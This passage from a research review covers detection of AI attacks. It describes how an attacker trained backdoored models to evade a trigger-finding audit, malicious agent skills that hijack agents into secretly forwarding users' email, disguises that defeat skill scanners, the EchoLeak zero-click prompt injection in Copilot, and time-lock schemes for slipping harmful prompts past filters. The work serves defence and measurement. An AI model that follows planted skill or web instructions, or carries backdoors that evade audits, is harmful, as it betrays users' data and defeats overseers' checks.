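The second step is essential because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others regardless of the training data. Raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In three cases where Khilar tried both versions, only the standardised scores identified the trigger.

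The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top-scoring token, which may be a word or a word fragment. It runs only the trusted base model, not the suspect one. The returned token was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, with triggers chosen after Khilar had finalized the method. For one of these models, SmolLM2, the method selected from 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then test phrases containing the returned token.

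Khilar then tried to defeat the method in several ways.

| What the attacker did | Part of the trigger recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then trained those layers on clean data as camouflage | 10 of 12 |
| Left many more layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Did the same, then filled those layers with changes unrelated to the backdoor | 0 of 16 |
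| Penalised the method's own score during training | 0 of 8 |

With the last attack, the backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. The same was true when the attacker filled the unchanged layers with random noise, but filling them with weight changes from a clean model destroyed the backdoor in half of the cases.

These results differ sharply from those of Haselhorst and colleagues, whose attacker weakened the backdoor by trying to hide it. One likely reason is that Khilar's attacker could calculate the exact score the defender would use, while the attacker against activation matching had to guess because the defender's copy didn't exist yet. The penalties also differed. Haselhorst and colleagues' attacker tried to make whole sets of activations resemble those of a clean model, while Khilar's only had to suppress the trigger's effect in certain layers.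 Too few backdoors have been tested to say that activation matching is harder to evade in general.

The method can also estimate whether a model has a backdoor. Two clean models trained with a lower learning rate caused false alarms until Khilar corrected for the size of their weight changes. After the correction, the method flagged none of six clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could be almost 40%. No model in the main tests had more than about half a billion weights, and all the backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong answer. The weight changes used for detection are a sign of the backdoor, not its mechanism. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, although a different edit, built from the recovered word, removed the backdoor.

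In each of the eight models trained with the penalty, part of the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the ten places the method examined, but another word scored higher overall. A version of the method that returned the top word from each place would have found every trigger. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this version would cause in clean models, or tested it against an attacker who trains a model to evade it.

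## Field studies of malicious agent skills

People download agent skills from strangers, as they do adapters. These skills are folders of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities, such as filling in PDF forms. One skill can contain both ordinary malware and a prompt injection, so it may need both kinds of detection. Researchers have searched published skills for malicious ones, whereas most studies of language-based attacks use attacks built for the test.

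### How an agent loads a skill

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. Every skill has a SKILL.md file, which begins with a name and a short description. At startup, the agent puts the names and descriptions of all installed skills into its system prompt. If a user's request seems to match a description, the agent loads the rest of that SKILL.md into its context window. It opens other files in the folder only as needed. It can also run a script without loading the code into its context, so the model may run code it has never examined.

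An agent should ignore commands in a web page, but it can't ignore a skill's instructions in the same way, because a skill is meant to tell the agent what to do. On a coding agent, a skill's scripts also typically run with the user's permissions, which may include access to passwords and private files. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others before use.

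### Malicious skills in two public registries

For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (first released in February 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community registries, which list skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. They scanned the skills for suspicious patterns, such as commands that download and run a program, and used a language model to check the written instructions for attempts to override the user or hide something. These checks left 4,287 candidates.

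The team ran each candidate several times in a sealed container with fake passwords and keys, stopping after 60 seconds. In 762 cases, the skill did something suspicious, such as sending a fake password to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed these cases independently, and a skill counted as malicious only if both rated it at least "probably malicious". They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries later removed all 157, which supports the classification.

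One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills, so statistics about the full set partly describe a single campaign. The publisher's skills impersonated well-known brands and shared template text saying they would never transmit the user's credentials, but they installed software from the attacker's server.

Liu and colleagues refer to a "three-month undetected window" before the skills were reported, but they don't say how long each skill was online. Skills first appeared in October 2025, so none could have been online for more than about three months by January, and many were newer.

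The researchers labelled 632 "vulnerabilities" in the 157 skills, meaning separate malicious features rather than programming mistakes. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in script files, so a scanner that checks only scripts would miss most of them.

SKILL.md can also contain commands for the agent to run, so the 84.2% of features found there were not all prompt injections. The study counts only 209 of the 632 features as instruction-level attacks. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md, the other 323 features there would be of other types, such as downloading programs or collecting passwords. Ordinary pattern matching can find many of these.

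### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues distinguish two main types of malicious skill. "Data thieves" download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials. "Agent hijackers" use text to override the agent's instructions. One email skill, for example, contained instructions to copy messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. Few skills both ran outside code and overrode the agent's instructions.

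| | Overrides instructions | Does not override instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs downloaded code | 8 | 110 |
| Does not run downloaded code | 16 | 23 |

Only 7% of the skills that ran downloaded code also overrode instructions, compared with 41% of the others. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the two features were unrelated, is

$$\frac{8 \times 23}{110 \times 16} \approx 0.1$$

A likely reason is that either method is enough by itself. A thief needs the agent to run one command that looks like a normal installation step, and an order to disobey the user would only attract attention. A hijacker uses access the agent already has, such as to a mailbox, and doesn't need to install anything.

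The large publisher's skills may make the separation look greater than it is. At least 83 of its 85 skills ran downloaded code. If none of the 85 overrode instructions, excluding them would change the comparison to about 24% against 42%, and with only 72 skills left, that difference could be due to chance.

The two types still leave different evidence. A monitor that looks for suspicious programs may catch a thief's download, but an email skill sending email would look normal. A language model may flag an order to keep a secret from the user, yet pass a thief's setup instructions as routine. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring both code execution and the meaning of the text.

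In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. They generated most of the malicious skills with a language model and kept those that passed a check in a sandbox. Cisco's scanner, using pattern matching alone, caught 46.9% of the code attacks and 18.7% of the text attacks. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model, caught 99.2% and 74.8%.

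A scanner that examines code and text together can detect both code attacks and text attacks. The full version of Sentry's scanner caught 99.8% of code attacks and 97.6% of text attacks, although the paper's abstract says that the strongest detector "collapses" on text attacks. However, the scanner had a false-positive rate of 23%.

Combining two specialized tools worked much worse. Guo and colleagues paired scanners for malicious software packages with prompt-injection detectors, including DataSentinel and MELON. When either tool could flag a skill on its own, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly every harmless one. When both tools had to flag it, some pairs caught only about 3% of the malicious skills. Neither tool checks whether a skill's code suits its stated purpose. For example, uploading a user's files is normal for a backup skill but is probably theft in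 a calculator.

### How skill scanners work

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) surveyed nine skill scanners. Five use only pattern matching. They search for suspicious strings or analyse the structure of the code, and one compares what a skill can do with the permissions it declares. Three combine pattern matching with a language model. The ninth relies on a language model to judge the skill, giving it the readable files and a fixed list of threats.

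Rules catch only the attacks that someone has thought to describe. A language model can also take a skill's purpose into account, but malicious skills can still be hard to identify because many legitimate ones also install software, run commands and request access keys.

The same scanner can perform very differently across tests. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 91 malicious and 50 harmless skills, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones.

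| Test | Cisco's language model used | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentTrap* | No | 29% | 10% |
| Guo and colleagues | No | 36% | 10% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No | 91% | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | 93% | 37% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Yes | 85% | 67% |

Part of the difference comes from the decision rule. When Truong-Le and colleagues ran the scanner without a language model, they counted a skill as flagged if the scanner raised even one alert. When they ran it with a small model of 8 billion weights, they used the scanner's own verdict. The skills in the tests also differed.

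Detectors raise many false alarms on unfamiliar skills, as text classifiers do on unfamiliar prompts. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged 13 public sources and tested trained detectors on sources left out of training. The strongest detector still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of harmless ones.

Scanners also disagree about skills in public use. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one. These counts can't show which scanner was right, but five accurate scanners would have agreed far more often.

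A more basic weakness is that scanners examine less than the agent can use. Ji and colleagues found that each of the nine scanners skips some folders, file types or other content, which saves time and reduces false alarms. A scan before installation also can't cover anything the skill creates while it is running.

To measure this blind spot, they disguised 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what the skills did, and tested eight of the nine scanners. When the disguise fully exploited the blind spot, each scanner missed over 90% of the skills it had previously caught. This was an adaptive attack by someone who could study the scanners' rules, which is realistic because the scanners are open source.

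### Watching what a skill does

The alternative is to run the skill and judge its effects. Ji and colleagues built a dynamic detector, SkillDetonate, which gives the skill to an ordinary agent in a sandbox. The agent also receives any new instructions the skill produces during the run. Opening a sensitive file in the sandbox returns a numbered marker instead of the real contents, and the detector follows that marker through files, programs and the agent's text. It raises an alarm if marked data goes to an unapproved network address, if the skill writes outside permitted folders, or if the skill installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

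The team tested SkillDetonate on 150 synthetic attacks, each in its original form and two disguised forms. It caught 96.7% and raised three false alarms in 150 runs of harmless skills, a false-positive rate of 2%. Turning off its tracking of sensitive data raised that rate to 16%, because harmless skills also open private files and use the network.

SkillDetonate caught an average of 87.3% of 622 malicious skills from public registries, again tested in three forms. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the original versions, compared with SkillDetonate's 87.6%, but only about 10% of the disguised ones.

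Most misses occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. A cautious agent can make a dangerous skill look safe, even though another agent might follow the instruction on a user's computer. Other skills did nothing because they needed a server or access key that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran out of time. A skill might also detect the sandbox and do nothing malicious there, as some ordinary malware does.

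These results don't show how well SkillDetonate would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Both disguises were meant to evade scanners that examine files, and no attacker revised a skill after SkillDetonate caught it. SkillDetonate also raises alarms only for data leaving the machine, unauthorised changes to files and untrusted programs, so it might miss a skill that made an agent recommend one company's products.

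Even a 2% false-positive rate is high for a registry. It would produce about 1,960 false alarms among the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected. If SkillDetonate caught 87.3% of the 157 known malicious skills, it would raise about 137 correct alarms. At 153 seconds per skill, scanning the whole collection one by one would take 174 days, though a registry could use many machines and scan only new or changed skills.

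Truong-Le and colleagues reduced the problem of the cautious agent by having their sandbox agent record each dangerous step it skipped and why. A group of language-model agents then judged the skill. The researchers tested the same judges with different evidence on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Evidence given to the judges | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
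| Skill contents | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Contents and pattern matches | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

The sandbox record helped the judges most overall. When they had only the pattern matches, they cleared slightly more benign skills but missed most of the attacks. The team ran each skill in the sandbox only once, so the results may vary between runs. It also did not test skills designed to evade the system.

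### Cases missing from a field sample

A field study can prove that people publish malicious skills and describe the ones it finds, but it can't measure its own detection rate because the sample is missing the attacks that nobody detected.

Liu and colleagues tried to estimate what they had missed by reviewing 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed as malicious. They classed 1.9% as attacks that needed more than one session to work, or about 78 if the same rate holds for all 4,130. Another 93.2% contained conditions that had not been met during the short test, and they call these skills "dormant malware" in the paper's appendix. If that label is right, there would be about 3,850 such skills, roughly 25 times the 157 confirmed. However, an untriggered condition is weak evidence of malice, and they treat 157 as a lower bound.

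The team also ran only a small sample of the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern. Its reported precision of 99.6% is weak evidence of precision on difficult cases, because the test set combined skills the team had already confirmed as malicious with skills that had raised no suspicion.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) compares a method that judges a skill's full content with one that uses a model's attention to select passages for judgment. Of 131 confirmed malicious skills, the first method found 81 and the second found 109, including 50 that the first missed. Together, the two methods found all 131, so their detection rates of 62% and 83% are shares of their combined finds and don't account for malicious skills that both missed. The overlap of 59 skills gives a rough idea of how many both missed.

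Both methods found 59 of the skills. If they made their mistakes independently, the total number of malicious skills would be about

$$N \approx \frac{81 \times 109}{59} \approx 150$$

which means that both missed about 19. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The real number is probably higher, because two methods that analyse the same text are likely to miss some of the same skills.

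The way researchers collect a sample also affects what it contains. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries by starting with published reports and then looking for related skills, including others from the same accounts. Two accounts supplied 81% of the 703, and 86.6% of the 703 delivered ordinary malware. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, detected 87.9% of these skills, but only 21.6% of the full benchmark and none of the 91 malicious skills in *AgentTrap*. Based on the field results alone, it would seem to be one of the best skill scanners.

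Only 12 of the 703 skills mainly targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions. The sample doesn't show whether such attacks are rare or often missed, because many scanners are worst at finding attacks made of text.

A snapshot also goes out of date. A later count in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills as Liu and colleagues had collected in January, and a skill can change after a scanner approves it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity Labs had found attackers cloning skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads. A registry that scans skills only at first upload would miss this kind of attack.

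## What providers and incident reports show about live attacks

Only the company that runs a model can see what its customers send, so much of the evidence about attacks on live services comes from the defenders. Providers can report only the attacks they notice. Threat researchers, who mostly work for security companies, search web pages and criminal forums. They can show that somebody wrote an attack, but seldom whether it worked on a model. A case study can explain which checks failed in one product, but not how often attackers succeed elsewhere.

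None of these reports gives the number of attacks missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. A provider that caught three out of three campaigns could publish the same report as one that caught three out of thirty.

### Distillation attacks on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which Chinese AI companies collected Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. Together, the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

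| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
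| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |

A single query from such a campaign looks ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its conclusions with complete reasoning. Honest customers ask for the same thing, so pointwise detection can barely distinguish them from attackers. Counting queries per account doesn't help much either, because accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer's coding agent could also produce.

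Anthropic identified the accounts by what they had in common. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Weak pieces of evidence can be strong when combined. Suppose one in a hundred honest accounts would send a certain kind of prompt on a given day. The chance that five unrelated honest accounts would all send it that day is (1/100)⁵, or one in ten billion. If five accounts with the same payment card all send it, they are almost certainly connected.

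Repeated prompts and shared infrastructure might still belong to an honest business. A company that builds a product on Claude may put every customer's question into the same template and send it from several accounts. Repetition and shared infrastructure are therefore better evidence of coordination than of distillation. The narrow focus on abilities that are valuable for training helps to distinguish distillation from honest use, as does the use of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but it doesn't publish the underlying records or a false-positive rate.

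Detection can also come too late, because a distiller keeps every answer it received before a ban. With 24,000 accounts that each last for 500 exchanges, it would collect 12 million answers. Accounts are also easy to replace. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic did, however, notice MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

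Anthropic gives no estimate of how many campaigns it missed. Two providers could in principle estimate how many both missed from the overlap between their lists of detected campaigns, as with the two methods for finding malicious skills. That estimate requires the providers to detect campaigns independently, but Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other AI companies, which probably improves detection and makes it harder to measure.

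### Distillation through other people's conversations

Anthropic's count of exchanges linked to distillation had risen sharply by September 2026, to almost 200 million, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). The company attributed 151 million of them, from May to July, to Alibaba. The increase doesn't show how much distillation grew, because better detection would also raise the count.

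The methods also changed. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some companies silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, or bought transcripts of conversations from resellers. Real customers make varied requests for real purposes, so this traffic lacks the repetition and narrow focus that exposed the earlier campaigns, though shared infrastructure might still reveal it.

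Bought transcripts are even harder to detect, because an ordinary user may have asked the questions for ordinary reasons, and the sale happens later, outside the provider's systems. In that case, the traffic contains no suspicious pattern for a monitor to find. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as elusive, although direct attacks may be simple enough to stop.

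The NSA, CISA and FBI describe other signs of adaptation in a joint advisory published in September 2026. They report that six Chinese firms, which they name, spread requests over several providers and routes so that no single provider sees the whole campaign, and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them. Some intermediaries also obscure information about the user, which removes evidence that Anthropic relied on. The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but it may rest partly on the AI companies' own data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI industry depends on distillation.

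### Where legitimate distillation ends

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes similar attacks from a wider range of people, with frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The prompts covered many tasks in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it doesn't say how many prompts arrived before the defence took effect.

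Distillation is a legitimate technique that AI companies use to make cheaper versions of their own large models, and Google sells it as a service to its cloud customers. Google and Anthropic object to people distilling their models without permission, which breaks their terms of service. The text of a query doesn't show whether a customer has permission, so a classifier has to infer it from who the customer is and what they seem to be doing. A researcher who collects 100,000 answers to study a model's errors could look much like someone who wants to copy the model.

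*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that critics have also accused the companies of hypocrisy, pointing to Anthropic's own data collection. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries for training. The criticism doesn't weaken the evidence of fraudulent accounts, but it makes it less obvious that a provider's terms of service should decide what counts as an attack. Detectors trained on a provider's labels will apply that provider's definition.

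### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A prompt injection may need only one message, far fewer than distillation requires. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) examine a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider with no account at the company could have obtained private data by sending a single crafted email. They call the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on anything.

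The EchoLeak attack on Copilot got past two Microsoft safeguards. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections, and a separate safeguard dealt with links in Copilot's answers, because a link's address can carry data to an attacker's server.

The classifier's failure is unsurprising after the experiments with adaptive attacks. The link check's failure is more instructive, because software that restricts links doesn't have to judge whether a sentence is malicious. However, an attack can still succeed if the software misses even one form of link that the product accepts.

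The attack also shows why adding layers can help less than expected. If each of two checks missed 10% of attacks at random, only 1% would pass both. But an attacker who finds a way past each check and combines the two methods can get through far more often.

Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025). Willison had already seen related attacks on a dozen products. In his view, the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the classifier misses the injection and the model follows it. Blocking one way to send data out leaves the combination in place if the product has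 other ways to send it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked against a real product. Researchers discovered the flaw, and nobody had caught a criminal using it. The case shows that a major product's checks could fail together against people who had studied them, but it can't show whether anyone else found the flaw before Microsoft fixed it.

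### Prompt injections on public web pages

Criminals have begun to experiment with prompt injection. The best evidence of scale comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), which describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers looked for well-known injection phrases, then used Gemini to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People reviewed the results.

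Most of the initial matches on the web were false alarms, such as research papers and security articles that quoted injections. The real injections were mostly pranks, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A few were designed to steal data or delete files, but Google found little sophistication and thought the file-deletion example was unlikely to work.

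Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The search excluded most social media and pages behind a login.

The initial search for known phrases probably affects the result even more. It would miss an injection written as a routine office note, the style that worked best in the adaptive experiments. The search finds crude attacks more easily, which may partly explain why the attacks it found were unsophisticated.

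*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account, describing prompt injection as "actively being weaponized". Its main example is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, on a page containing 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 reported this in December 2025 as the first such attack it had seen on automated advertisement review.

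But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed advertisement checker. Its figures look less alarming than its summary. The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%). Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, and attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5%. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a crude order to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it.

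### From trade-press stories to the original research

News coverage can make a few observed attacks seem widespread. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* combines Google's study with one by the security company Forcepoint and describes the web as steadily filling with traps for AI agents. Google's findings were closer to a collection of pranks and experiments, with a rising number of malicious cases.

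Some reports may also describe the same attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, an account of Forcepoint's work from April 2026, includes an injection that tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. A month earlier, Unit 42 had described an injection on two related websites that used the same amount and payment service. These may be copies or separate sightings of one experiment, so adding up cases from different reports could count the same attack twice.

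Researchers continued to find attempts at theft over the summer. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found hidden text on websites meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The aim is plainly criminal, but the presence of this text isn't evidence that an agent paid.

In August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, covered a market for attack tools that Proofpoint had described in July in *Notes from Underground*. Proofpoint's report is more cautious than Underhill's headline. Proofpoint found sellers on closed criminal forums advertising tools that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. It calls the tools experimental and had not yet seen regular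 or large-scale use of hidden instructions in email. It suspects that most criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well.

Malware scanners can miss prompt injections. VirusTotal's antivirus engines found nothing wrong with one of the advertised PDFs because it contained no malicious code, only an instruction to send spreadsheets to an outside address. Proofpoint also doubted that an agent would always process the instruction, given where the seller had put it. The file could therefore pass a scan and still fail as an attack, and a count of malicious files would show neither result.

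The market still matters for detection because a seller can test an injection against the popular detectors once and sell the result to many customers, who then benefit from an adaptive attack without carrying one out. None of these reports shows that sellers already do this.

### How providers act on the limits of detection

Providers increasingly treat detection as one defence among several. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't "solve" indirect injection and then leave it behind.

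To counter distillation, Anthropic has tightened identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. These checks can make new accounts more expensive even if the detector misses the campaign. Attackers have responded to similar restrictions before. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes criminals who automate registration, use specialised intermediary software and constantly replace accounts to get anonymous access to premium models.

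Google says its real-time defences can reduce the performance of models trained on stolen answers, and Anthropic is developing safeguards with the same aim. These could work against a campaign that a provider suspects but can't prove, as long as honest customers still get good answers. But distillers may notice, so providers would have to make the countermeasures hard to detect. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of the answers they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures.

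The most drastic response is to withhold a model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic could have released the models with stricter filters instead, but these would probably have refused more honest requests. The company is giving up revenue to wait for better filters, so it presumably doubts the present ones, at least for its next models.

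The pause prevents the public from misusing models that Anthropic hasn't released. It doesn't address misuse or distillation of models already on sale, and it doesn't bind competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and has promised them access similar to an employee's.

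In the essay, Amodei writes that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The kind of test will largely determine what the pause achieves. A decision to resume releases would be more convincing if outsiders with time, money and detailed knowledge of the filters had first tested them with adaptive attacks.

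## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Anthropic is holding back new models until its filters improve. Experiments can't show how far filters can improve, because the failure of one detector doesn't rule out a better one. A few mathematical proofs cover every detector of a given kind, including ones that nobody has built. Each reaches a pessimistic conclusion that depends on assumptions about the attacker, the detector and the model.

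### Cohen's proof about computer viruses

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can distinguish every virus from every harmless program from their code alone. A virus here is a program that infects other programs. Suppose a perfect detector, D, existed. An attacker could write a program that runs D on its own code and infects other programs exactly when D labels it harmless. D would be wrong whichever label it gave, so a perfect detector can't exist.

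Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning no program can solve it correctly in every case. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several other undecidable problems in malware analysis, including detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger.

Antivirus software is still useful, because the proof rules out only a detector that is always right. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the argument relies on one specially constructed program, and that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Because any detector must make some errors, antivirus companies choose a balance between false alarms and missed viruses. Cohen similarly concluded that a defender might accept some errors in order to catch many viruses, since any particular virus can be detected even though any particular detector can be evaded. He also warned that an attacker who knows a detector's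 threshold can stay below it.

Undecidability doesn't apply to a language model with fixed weights and a limited context window. Such a model accepts a finite number of prompts, so a tester could in principle find any trigger by trying them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. The newer proofs therefore concern detectors with limited time or data.

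### Harmful prompts behind a time lock

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that screens prompts for an untrusted model and uses much less computation than the model does. The filter's designers can query the model during development, but the filter has no access to the model's internals when it runs. The paper proves that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model whose harmful prompts can't be distinguished from the innocent ones by any filter much faster than the model.

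A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. The proof uses a design from 1996. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

$$s = r^{\,2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on t times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The maker has a shortcut, because anyone who knows the primes can first replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

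If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. The saving is trivial with numbers this small, but with primes hundreds of digits long and t equal to a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications. The theorem assumes that solvers have no shortcut of their own, because nobody has proved this.

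The attacker still has to hide the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to pick each word. The attacker replaces those numbers with a puzzle and a harmful request that only the puzzle's solution can decrypt. The replacements also look random, so the prompt reads like any other. The specially built model recovers them from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter could recover them too, but it would run out of time before solving the puzzle.

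The required gap in computing power may be very large. If the puzzle takes t steps, the formal theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½, a puzzle of 10¹² steps would defeat filters limited to well under a million steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power might fall outside the theorem. Ball and colleagues consider a gap realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

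They also prove that some versions of the attack defeat any efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model. In these versions, the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the attacker encrypts the request with a public key and the model holds the matching private key. The proofs rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the attack works only on a model that has been given the secret or private key.

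Even the main theorem relies on a very strange model, built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. The hidden message is also short, so in effect it selects a request from a list stored in the model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked contrived have turned out to be real before. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. This precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it isn't evidence that any existing chat model can be attacked this way. The theorem also doesn't imply that harmful requests in plain English are hard to detect.

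### Answers whose harm is hard to compute

Ball and colleagues also prove that output filters can fail, even if the filter receives both the prompt and the answer, as an exchange classifier does, and can use more computing power than the model. For any model with sufficiently varied answers, there is an altered model whose answers are harmful by some standard of harm, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's answers. The proof again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

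In the proof, the altered model hides a puzzle in the wording of its answer, and the puzzle's solution determines how harmful the answer is. Neither the model nor the filter can look up the harm, which Ball and colleagues treat as observable only in the outside world, once somebody acts on the answer. Since the model doesn't have to solve the puzzle this time, it can make the puzzle far too hard for any practical filter.

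Their more practical example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. A filter may be unable to determine its consequences. But they also note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for a weapon are closer to that case, because a person has to understand them to misuse them, and a capable filter could usually interpret them too. The main exception is an answer in a code that only the attacker can read.

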